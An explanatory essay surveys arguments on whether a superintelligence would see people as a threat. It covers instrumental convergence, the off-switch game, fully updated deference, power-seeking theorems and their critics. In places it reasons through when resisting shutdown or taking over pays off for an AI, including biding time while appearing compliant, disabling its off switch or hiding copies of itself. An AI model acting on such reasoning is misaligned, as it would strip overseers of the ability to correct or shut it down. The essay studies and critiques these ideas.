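# Would a Superintelligence Treat People as a Threat, and Would It Confine or Monitor Them?

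## What is the worry that a superintelligence would treat people as a danger or a burden?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, strategy and persuasion. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, takes much the same definition from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nobody has built such a system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it could follow soon after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. AI systems would then help design their successors, and each generation could speed up work on the next. Rendall and colleagues suggest the resulting AI might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

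The worry is that a superintelligence would have reasons to act against people. People could endanger it by switching it off or building a competitor. They could also be a burden, because they use land, energy and materials and would have little to offer a machine that does nearly everything better. Some writers conclude that it would kill everyone. Others think it would more likely deny people certain technologies, watch them, make deals with them or ignore them.

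A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. For a patient who takes a bitter medicine, health is the final goal and taking the medicine is an instrumental one. Much of the worry rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

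An AI is misaligned if it has goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. First, the makers may specify the wrong objective, as the sorcerer's apprentice did, and the AI may follow what they wrote even if it understands what they meant. Second, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, may produce goals the makers did not intend. The reward shows little about why the system behaves as it does, because many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour once the system is in use. The likelihood of misalignment remains controversial. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043.

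Takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power from people without their agreement. Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of control over their collective future. A takeover would disempower people all at once, but people could also gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back. Neither word implies that anybody dies. For instance, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes the threat as AI systems "disempowering humans entirely", which could mean that everyone is dead or that everyone is alive but powerless.

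### Where people could stand in the AI's plans

The word "threat" often covers several quite different grounds an AI might have for doing something about people. In Sparrow's summary of Bostrom, a superintelligence might come to see people as a threat or at least a nuisance, or it might use them up as raw material for some carelessly chosen goal. A fuller list has five positions:

- A threat. People can act against the AI: they can shut it down, retrain it or build a rival superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear could run both ways. People would fear that the AI was gaining the upper hand, the AI would anticipate a shutdown, and each side might have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.
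- An obstacle. People are in the way without trying to resist anything. The standard illustration comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the valley. The builder has nothing against ants and floods them anyway.
- A resource. The AI can use people, as labour or, at the grim end, as matter.
- A burden. People cost more than they bring. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, has a small example in a footnote on *The Matrix*, a film in which machines farm human bodies for electricity. A body yields about as much electricity as a potato, Eden remarks, and costs a lot more to farm.
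- A trading partner. People have something the AI wants and can get more cheaply by exchange than by force. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, compares this to plants and fungi that have swapped nutrients for hundreds of millions of years with no fondness on either side.

One person can occupy several of these positions at once. To an AI running in a data centre, an engineer at the power station that supplies it is a resource because they keep the power on, a threat because they could cut it off, and a possible trading partner for both reasons. This mix would change over time. If robots learn to run the power station, the engineer becomes less useful to the AI, and may or may not become less dangerous to it.

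The distinctions between a threat, an obstacle and a burden matter because a different change would remove each problem. People stop being a threat when they lose the capacity to do harm, but they could remain an obstacle, because they would still need food and occupy land that an AI might want for something else. They would be a burden only if the AI were already supporting them or wanted what they consume.

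### What it could do about them

An AI with any of these reasons to act could respond in several ways. It could kill people. It could confine them, which here means limiting where they can go, what they can build or what technology they can use. People who could farm, marry and travel freely but not make computer chips would count as confined. It could monitor them closely enough to detect and stop acts that would threaten it. It could bargain, offering them something in return for being left in peace or threatening them if they refuse. Or it could leave them alone, because they cannot hurt it or because it has gone elsewhere.

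An AI could easily combine these courses. Confinement would be hard to enforce without some monitoring, and a bargain may include inspections. Kornetzke lists more options. Negotiation and deterrence are forms of bargaining, and an AI that isolated itself or left Earth would be leaving people alone. Manipulating people and becoming indispensable to them fit less neatly. They are closest to confinement, because people would lose the will or the ability to act against the AI, even without physical barriers.

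This worry raises two questions that people often confuse in public debate. The first is whether a superintelligence would have a reason to neutralise people, meaning to make them unable to stop or harm it. The second is which means it would choose if it did. A government that fears a militia can disarm it, jail its leaders, tap their phones or buy them off, and we can't predict which it will do just from knowing that it is afraid.

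The two questions also depend on different evidence. Whether the AI has a reason to neutralise people depends on its goals and on what people could still do to it. How it would do so depends on how much effort and resources each option takes and how much danger would remain afterwards. An AI with no reason to fear people could still harm them, just as someone building a dam can flood an anthill without fearing the ants.

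### Why the argument needs neither malice nor consciousness

Hawking's example doesn't involve hatred. Most writers on the subject have in mind an indifferent superintelligence, one that places no value, positive or negative, on people themselves. Eden supports this view by pointing out that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, with no wish to enslave pigs, and that hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to exterminate it.

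The worry doesn't depend on consciousness either, for a similar reason. Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious, in the sense of having subjective experience, to be dangerous. Developers train AI systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies, and these strategies work or fail whether or not the system experiences anything, just as a chess program protects its king without fearing checkmate.

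Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, reaches a similar conclusion from Darwinian evolution. Cashmore argues that people imagine machines rebelling because they project human emotions and drives onto them. Yet living things survive without any conscious desire to, and an unfeeling system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies toward self-preservation. In the mechanism Rendall and colleagues describe, which also requires no feelings, an AI resists shutdown because shutdown would thwart almost any aim it had. Cashmore's mechanism differs in that it requires no planning, only competition among variants, some of which last longer than others.

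### From Butler to the paperclip factory

The worry is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were developing so fast that they would one day be to people what people are to horses and dogs. He expected the machines to be kind masters but still called for all of them to be destroyed. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has done roughly that. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage they should be expected to take control as Butler had described. In a radio talk the same year, he said that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at the right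 moments, but that the species would still feel humbled.

Butler's comparison with domestic animals reappears in the best-known line in this literature, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets", which is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. Sparrow takes the line from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which quotes Minsky directly. The attribution is fairly good, but it rests on one journalist's interview, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". There are also other versions of the line. American Heritage (2001) reports Minsky saying that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which is close to the opposite. Sparrow objects that even the pets of kind owners are not free.

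The rest of Darrach's article has held up better than its forecast of human-level intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky responded to the suggestion of unplugging a machine that got out of hand by saying that switching off a system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. Darrach already explained that there "need be no question of computer malice", since an autonomous computer might write itself a program that overrode its ethical instructions.

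Popular culture portrayed hostile machines, such as the murderous Skynet of the *Terminator* films. Researchers came to worry instead about an indifferent optimiser, a system that pursues a goal as far as it can and has no feelings about the people in its way. In Bostrom's standard example from 2003, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips, and it starts turning first the Earth and then stretches of space into paperclip factories. Eden reported in 2016 that nearly all serious accounts rejected the robot uprising and located the risk in indifference. An indifferent system could still come into conflict with people, because they may try to turn it off.

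### The argument in public, autumn 2026

The question reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*; the worry was about future systems that could improve themselves. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set other people's estimates beside Hubinger's, though not all were for the same outcome. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% was for extinction, while the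 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was for things going "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control permanently of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and said that most people "could" then die. These are personal judgements, and Axios acknowledged that outsiders could not validate the warnings.

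A common reply was that extermination does not follow from being seen as a threat. Kornetzke granted nearly all of the worry's premises, including an autonomous AI with incompatible goals that knows people could shut it down, but asked why it would fight eight billion people over one planet when almost everything else within reach is empty. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) went further, arguing that an AI powerful enough to end humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. That argument is weaker because it assumes that intelligence leads to good values. Rendall and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether intelligent creatures would converge on the same moral insights, and that an AI which grasped them might still not act on them. Kornetzke's argument doesn't need that assumption, because killing is only one of several options and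 its drawbacks have to be weighed against those of the others. But it is less comforting than it sounds, since some of the alternatives Kornetzke offers, such as manipulating people or becoming impossible to control, would leave people alive but disempowered.

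## Why would a machine with its own goals want to stop people interfering?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) imagined a chess-playing robot with no hostility toward people and no built-in instinct for survival. He argued that, without special precautions, it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

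A robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that a nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument and explain it to friends, while adults at some lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

### From a goal to a reason to keep going

Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition allows that designers could build a machine that behaves differently. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most other things they want.

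Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form, which the book *Superintelligence* later developed at length. It rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. Instrumental convergence, the second thesis, then allows some prediction even when the final goal is unknown, because the shared instrumental goals are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom listed five of them, of which better reasoning and better technology matter less here than the other three:

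- Self-preservation. If a goal reaches into the future, an agent that still exists then can help to achieve it. The agent needn't value its survival for its own sake.
- Keeping its goals unchanged, which Bostrom called goal-content integrity. If someone reprogrammed the chess robot to play checkers as well, it would have less time for chess. Judged by the goal it has now, that is a loss.
- Gaining resources. Omohundro's robot could use more computing power, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it could use money for chess books and tutors.

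Bostrom suggested that for software, keeping the same goal may matter more than survival. A program can copy itself, and a copy with the same goal carries on the work even if the original is gone, whereas the original would stop pursuing that goal if its goal were changed. An agent might still rewrite its own goals in some cases, for example so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

An AI with a modest goal might still keep seeking resources. Suppose its only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, and then to check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but Bostrom pointed out that the AI would have no reason to stop if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. It could also use resources for backups and defences.

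People enter the argument only at this point. The full chain runs as follows:

1. The AI has a final goal that depends on what happens later.
2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has plenty of resources.
3. People are able to take each of these away.
4. So, other things being equal, the AI does better by its own goal if people can't interfere or choose not to.

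In a footnote, Bostrom connected this argument to people, as threats and as resources. He also allowed that, in some circumstances, an AI's best way to calculate pi might be to promote human welfare. But the AI would behave well only as long as those circumstances lasted.

The second step fails in some cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that staying in operation is useless to a system that has finished its task or can leave the rest to another system. The fourth step also depends heavily on the phrase "other things being equal". An AI may have several goals, and Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, could conflict with self-preservation.

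### Four ways people could interfere

People could interfere with such a machine in at least four ways, and each damages something different.

People could switch the machine off, which would end its own work toward its goal. A copy or a successor with similar goals might still continue that work.

People could change the machine's goals by retraining it or editing its code. It would keep running, perhaps more capably than before, but it would pursue different goals. An AI that cared only about its present goal might consider this worse than being switched off, because the altered system could work against that goal.

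People could compete with the machine for resources even without trying to stop it. For example, the machine can't use the electricity that heats a town's houses in winter.

Finally, people could build a rival superintelligence. Even if they were too weak to stop the first AI themselves, they might be able to build another that could, so the ability to build advanced AI may be the most dangerous thing they would have left.

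The first two amount to a power of veto. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that this power reduces the value of almost any goal an AI regards as settled, because the AI must expect to achieve less if people might revoke the goal before it is achieved. Clark adds that this gives the AI an incentive to act only if it has a way of reducing the risk whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Otherwise, the AI would merely be better off without the veto.

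A machine whose goal wasn't settled might not resist interference. If it wasn't sure it had the right goal, it might have a use for people who could stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a simple mathematical game between a person and a robot. The robot's purpose is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know exactly what the person wants. When considering an action, it can act immediately without asking, tell the person its plan and wait for them to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

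Suppose the act has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. That is better than switching itself off, so a robot with only those two options would act.

Now suppose that the person knows whether the act is good and will stop it if it isn't. If the robot waits, there is a 60% chance that it gets permission and produces 10, and a 40% chance that the person switches it off and it produces nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, because it learns from the person's decision whether the act is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person chooses perfectly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains whenever it thinks the act could be either good or bad.

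The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table extends the example to other probabilities and adds a person who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the act is good or bad.

| Chance that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Value of waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
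| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the person's judgment is perfect, the benefit of waiting falls from 4 to 1, then to 0.1 and finally to 0 as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that is certain has no reason to prefer waiting over bypassing the person, or the reverse. If the person can make mistakes, the robot has a reason to bypass the person well before it is certain. In this example, waiting is better only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot's best guess would be wrong.

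Sometimes a machine would be right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might have grounds for seeing every adult in roughly the same way as that toddler. Designers can't solve this problem by making the machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because then it couldn't do much for them.

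A person may also choose badly for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In that version, even an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because it may know something that would have changed the person's mind. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the AI defer less.

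The result also depends on the robot's purpose. The robot waits because the person's choice is evidence about what it is trying to achieve. A machine that cares only about paperclips learns nothing about paperclips when an engineer reaches for the plug, so the off switch is only a hazard to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person's decision is unrelated to the value of the act, waiting never beats the better of the other two options. The game therefore describes a way to build a machine that would accept interference, but it gives no reason to expect this from a machine that is already misaligned.

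### Fully updated deference

Critics argue that the solution could fail even for a machine that is unsure of its goal, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference, after Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. An AI that can learn about its goal from people's behaviour has an option that the off-switch game leaves out. It can avoid shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can, and then pursue the goal without deferring to anyone. Because the AI can foresee that it will stop needing people's guidance, it has a reason to protect itself now.

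The numerical example shows why this is a serious difficulty. Suppose the robot disables its switch, finds out by observation whether the act is good, and goes ahead only if it is. This is worth 6, the same as waiting for a perfect judge and more than the 5 it could expect from the fallible one. The robot needed only the information, which it could get without leaving the person in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that, in their model, the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information about the goal.

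*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that has wrongly concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. Its makers see the mistake and try to turn it off, explaining that they are better placed to fill the universe with the right colour. The AI asks what the colour is. Once they tell it, it no longer needs their guidance, but it still wrongly believes that people want paperclips.

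The same blog post records an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading defender of the objection. Russell replied that the example works only because the AI started out giving zero probability to the truth about what people want. He said an AI that considered more possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. If it ended up very slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they would achieve without it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, and that it may reach that point while still uncertain. He expected any learning rule that people currently know how to specify to settle on something far from human values.

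They disagree about whether an AI could form a mistaken picture of human values that no further evidence would correct. If it couldn't, its refusal to shut down might do little harm, but if it could, the AI's uncertainty about those values would only delay the conflict. In either case, an AI that is still learning needs people as a source of evidence, but it could get much of that evidence by watching them without obeying them.

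### What would a takeover be worth?

An AI could have a reason to resist people and still conclude that it would lose more than it gained by resisting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) offers a simple way to compare those gains and losses.

In the model, the AI receives a reward *r* for each time step in which it operates. It values later rewards less than immediate ones, multiplying a reward's value by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step away is worth 99% as much as the same reward now. As long as people remain in control, there is a fixed probability *p* at each step that they will shut the AI down permanently, after which it receives nothing. Saklakov's main example sets *p* at 1%.

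The AI can comply and accept the risk of shutdown, or it can "confront" people, which means taking control from them permanently. Confrontation carries a one-time penalty, *C*, and takes up the first step, so the AI gets no reward for that step. It then receives *r* at every later step, with no risk of shutdown.

If it complies, it has to discount each future reward twice, once for the delay and once for the chance that it will no longer be running. The total is

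r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With Saklakov's numbers this is r / 0.0199, or about 50.25r. The value of a takeover is

γr / (1 − γ) − C = 99r − C.

The AI therefore does better by taking over if the penalty for doing so is less than about 48.7r, the reward from nearly 49 steps of normal operation. Without any risk of shutdown, complying would be worth 100r, and taking over would never be better, even with no penalty. A 1% risk of shutdown at each step accumulates and cuts the value of complying by about half. The AI in this model gains no extra resources from taking over and has no conflict with people except over the off switch, so self-preservation is its only reason to take over.

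Whether takeover is worthwhile depends heavily on the AI's patience. If takeover is free and the risk is 1%, it is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 0.91. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 that faced a 10% risk would spend no more than about 3.7r to remove it. At a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk, the AI would not take over even for free, because it would lose a reward now for the sake of a future it hardly values. The model doesn't fix the length of a step, so we can't convert these figures into days or years without further assumptions about the AI and its overseers.

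Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which favours confrontation. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *q*, and that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing because people shut it down. If the attempt itself involves no losses, it is worth *q* × 99r, which exceeds the 50.25r from compliance only if *q* is above about 51%. In Saklakov's example, an AI that thought it had an even chance of winning would therefore do better to comply. If the attempt lost the AI 10r whether or not it succeeded, *q* would have to be above about 61%.

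The answer is sensitive to the risk of shutdown. The next table uses the same formulas and the same discount factor of 0.99, but with one risk lower than Saklakov's and one higher.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of complying | Highest cost worth paying for a certain takeover | Lowest chance of success that justifies a free attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0r | 8.0r | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3r | 48.7r | 51% |
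| 10% | 9.2r | 89.8r | 9% |

An AI that people are unlikely to shut down has a lot to lose from a failed takeover, so it would need to be nearly sure of winning. One that expects to be shut down soon has little to lose and might attempt a takeover with a one-in-ten chance of success. If the risk of shutdown at each step is below about 0.01%, the AI does better by complying, even if a takeover were certain to succeed and involved no losses. In this model, then, an off switch alone doesn't make confrontation worthwhile unless the AI is more patient than the example assumes. Saklakov then considers how people would respond if they knew the AI's incentives, which makes the risk of shutdown depend on how much people and the AI fear each other.

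The model also assumes that the AI either confronts people immediately or never does. If confrontation always succeeds and carries a fixed penalty, an AI that is going to do it gains nothing by waiting. But a real system might be growing more capable. Suppose its chance of success is 30% today and will be 90% in ten steps, and an attempt carries no penalty. Trying now is worth about 30r, complying forever about 50r, and complying for ten steps before trying about 82r, after accounting for the chance of shutdown during those steps. While it waited, the AI would look just like one that intended to comply forever.

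Two of Saklakov's broader conclusions are weaker than the arithmetic. The first is that an aligned AI would never confront people. Saklakov models an aligned AI as one that would always lose more than it could gain from confrontation, so the conclusion follows from the definition and doesn't show whether anyone can build such an AI. The second is that almost any misaligned AI would try to escape the risk of shutdown. Saklakov takes this from theorems about power-seeking, which have their own limits.

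### One word for many acts

The largest gap in the model is that it doesn't distinguish between kinds of confrontation. Saklakov uses "confront" for disabling an off switch, evading oversight, seizing resources and removing the threat by force. In the model, these all lead to the same state, in which the AI keeps running and people can't stop it. But the acts would differ greatly in their drawbacks for the AI and their chances of success, and their consequences for people range from negligible to fatal. The calculation can therefore show that an AI has a reason to remove the risk of shutdown, but not which of these acts it would choose.

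Clark reaches the same limit with a different argument, concluding that an AI might respond to people's veto by removing them, complying with them, making itself indispensable or influencing them, depending on the downsides of each. Bostrom likewise warned that we can predict the convergent goals but not how an agent will pursue them. A superintelligence could find plans that people wouldn't readily think of.

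Some of the alternatives may not involve taking control of people. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, describes one in which an AI cooperates with people while it builds its own industry in space. It would still depend on Earth for complex parts at first, so an early fight would be especially damaging. As it came to depend less on equipment that people controlled, the probability of shutdown would fall step by step, whereas in Saklakov's model that probability stays fixed until the AI takes over. Potapov treats this strategy qualitatively and doesn't calculate when it would be the better choice. The strategy also requires people to tolerate a machine that is gradually moving beyond their reach.

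According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), an AI that only wanted to avoid shutdown would have a reason to disempower humanity if it regarded that as necessary for staying on. But it might be able to stay on by hiding a copy of itself in a data centre that nobody knew about. Whether that would be enough depends on how likely people were to find the copy and what else they could do to the AI while it was hiding.

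## Does that reasoning lead all the way to disempowering humanity?

An AI that hides a copy of itself in a data centre has resisted people, but it hasn't gained any power over them. Several more steps lie between that and the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set them out as six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones for granted. By 2070:

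1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy and persuasion. These systems will make plans, and they will understand what power could do for them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
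4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. This will grow until AI systems have permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that all of this would happen at about 5%, and a year later he put it at more than 10%. The combined chance can be that low even if no single premise is unlikely. If each of the six had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 5%. The argument doesn't depend on a superintelligence or a single AI taking over, because the damage could add up across many systems that are better than people at only some important tasks.

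The premises about alignment and power-seeking rest largely on instrumental convergence. In Carlsmith's version, if a system makes strategic plans toward goals its makers didn't intend, we should by default expect it to seek power in ways they didn't intend either. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim because exceptions are possible. For instance, an AI that runs an electricity grid might wrongly but cleverly plan to send electricity to only one of two towns during a storm, without ever considering how to gain more control over the grid.

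### Finding power useful and seizing it

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this kind of argument needs the strongest of three claims, while its defenders mostly support the weakest:

- Power would help with a wide range of final goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

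Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. We can show that money is useful by looking at one goal at a time, but to show that someone would steal it, we have to know what else they care about and how much. In the same way, showing that power would help an AI achieve its goals doesn't show that the AI would disempower humanity to get it.

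How far an agent would go is a separate question. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks people don't try to rule the world partly because they would fail, but also because most of them find the prospect unappealing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, are more pessimistic and think many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely.

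Almost any AI will be misaligned to some degree, but a small degree isn't enough to support the claim that it would disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He says misalignment would be enough if the AI gave people's loss of control far too little weight, or if it valued something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss.

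Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 points. It would leave people in charge if taking over gained it only factories worth 10 points, but it would take over for a galaxy's worth of factories valued at a million points. An AI that counted disempowerment as a loss of only 1 point would take over even for the 10 points. So an AI with a strong aversion to disempowering humanity could still be dangerous if the value it placed on its other goals had no upper limit.

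### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for mathematical support for this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied idealised agents in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function sets the reward it receives in each one. The agents in the theorems know how their environment works and always act in the best possible way for their reward function.

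In a small example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or stay on and settle in any of three other states, A, B and C. We give each state a different reward, say 1, 2, 3 or 4. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will go to the state worth 4 and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. The shutdown state is worth 4 in 6 of them, so the other 18, or three quarters, favour staying on. If staying on left 99 states open, the share would be 99%.

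Turner and colleagues prove a more general result about choices that keep more options open. Suppose one choice keeps open a copy of everything that another does, and more. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Many models represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so the best policies in those models tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to avoid the nearest ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

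They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If we draw the rewards at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state can expect 0.5, while one that can choose the best of three states can expect 0.75. Gaining more power in this sense isn't always the best move. In one of their examples, it is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

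This definition doesn't mention power over people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that the best policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they said they didn't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others. They also wrote that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

### Counting goals and predicting them

In the small case, 18 of the 24 possible reward functions favour staying on, but an AI would have a three-quarters chance of favouring it only if training were equally likely to produce each one. Suppose developers try to make shutdown the best outcome whenever people ask for it, and succeed 95 times out of 100. Only 5% of their systems would then favour staying on. If developers instead rewarded their systems only for finished work, nearly all the systems might favour staying on. Turner and colleagues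 noted that some reward functions may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one, but warned that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Later theorems by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, don't assume that agents always make the best choice. The theorems apply to any decision-maker that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing some setting, such as its goal, can change what it chooses. In one toy example, the decision-maker picks option A if its setting is 1 and option B if its setting is 2 through 6, so it picks B for five of the six settings. These theorems cover far more realistic systems than the earlier ones, but they still rely on counting settings, and training doesn't make every setting equally likely.

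Clark cites a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that takes more account of training. They argue that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument excludes goals that training would have corrected, but a forecast would still require some idea of which of the remaining goals training tends to produce.

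Turner later criticized the original paper, mainly because it treated reward as what a trained agent tries to get, when training by reward may produce an agent with other aims. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, though he still finds the 2022 results informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences.

### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad argues that the theorems bear on the wrong part of the argument. If an AI already has a goal that would disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop it, but doesn't explain why it would have that goal. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in the theorems' sense.

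Thorstad also argues that the counting method can support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a region that an AI can enter but never leave, where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If we put nine Dreamland states beside A, B and C, the best of the twelve states is in Dreamland for three quarters of the assignments. By the earlier reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove.

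The natural reply is that an intelligent agent would notice that the Dreamland states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that it abandons the counting argument, because the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do. This seems right, and it weakens the theorems as predictions. An AI that wants paperclips still gets none in Dreamland, however many Dreamland states there are, so the older, informal argument, which didn't rely on counting, is weakened less.

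Thorstad also objects that the share of shuffles favouring an action doesn't show how likely an agent is to take it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and swapping those numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would make the great majority of shuffles favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing and capacity to learn didn't pick his values at random. He expects that a superintelligence, even with imperfect training, could reliably learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting itself down. This last step is much more disputable, since it assumes that an AI that learned this would also care about it.

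### If an AI's desires really were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's goals are random and uses decision theory to work out what it would do if it were rational. He finds that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more options later. He thinks these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

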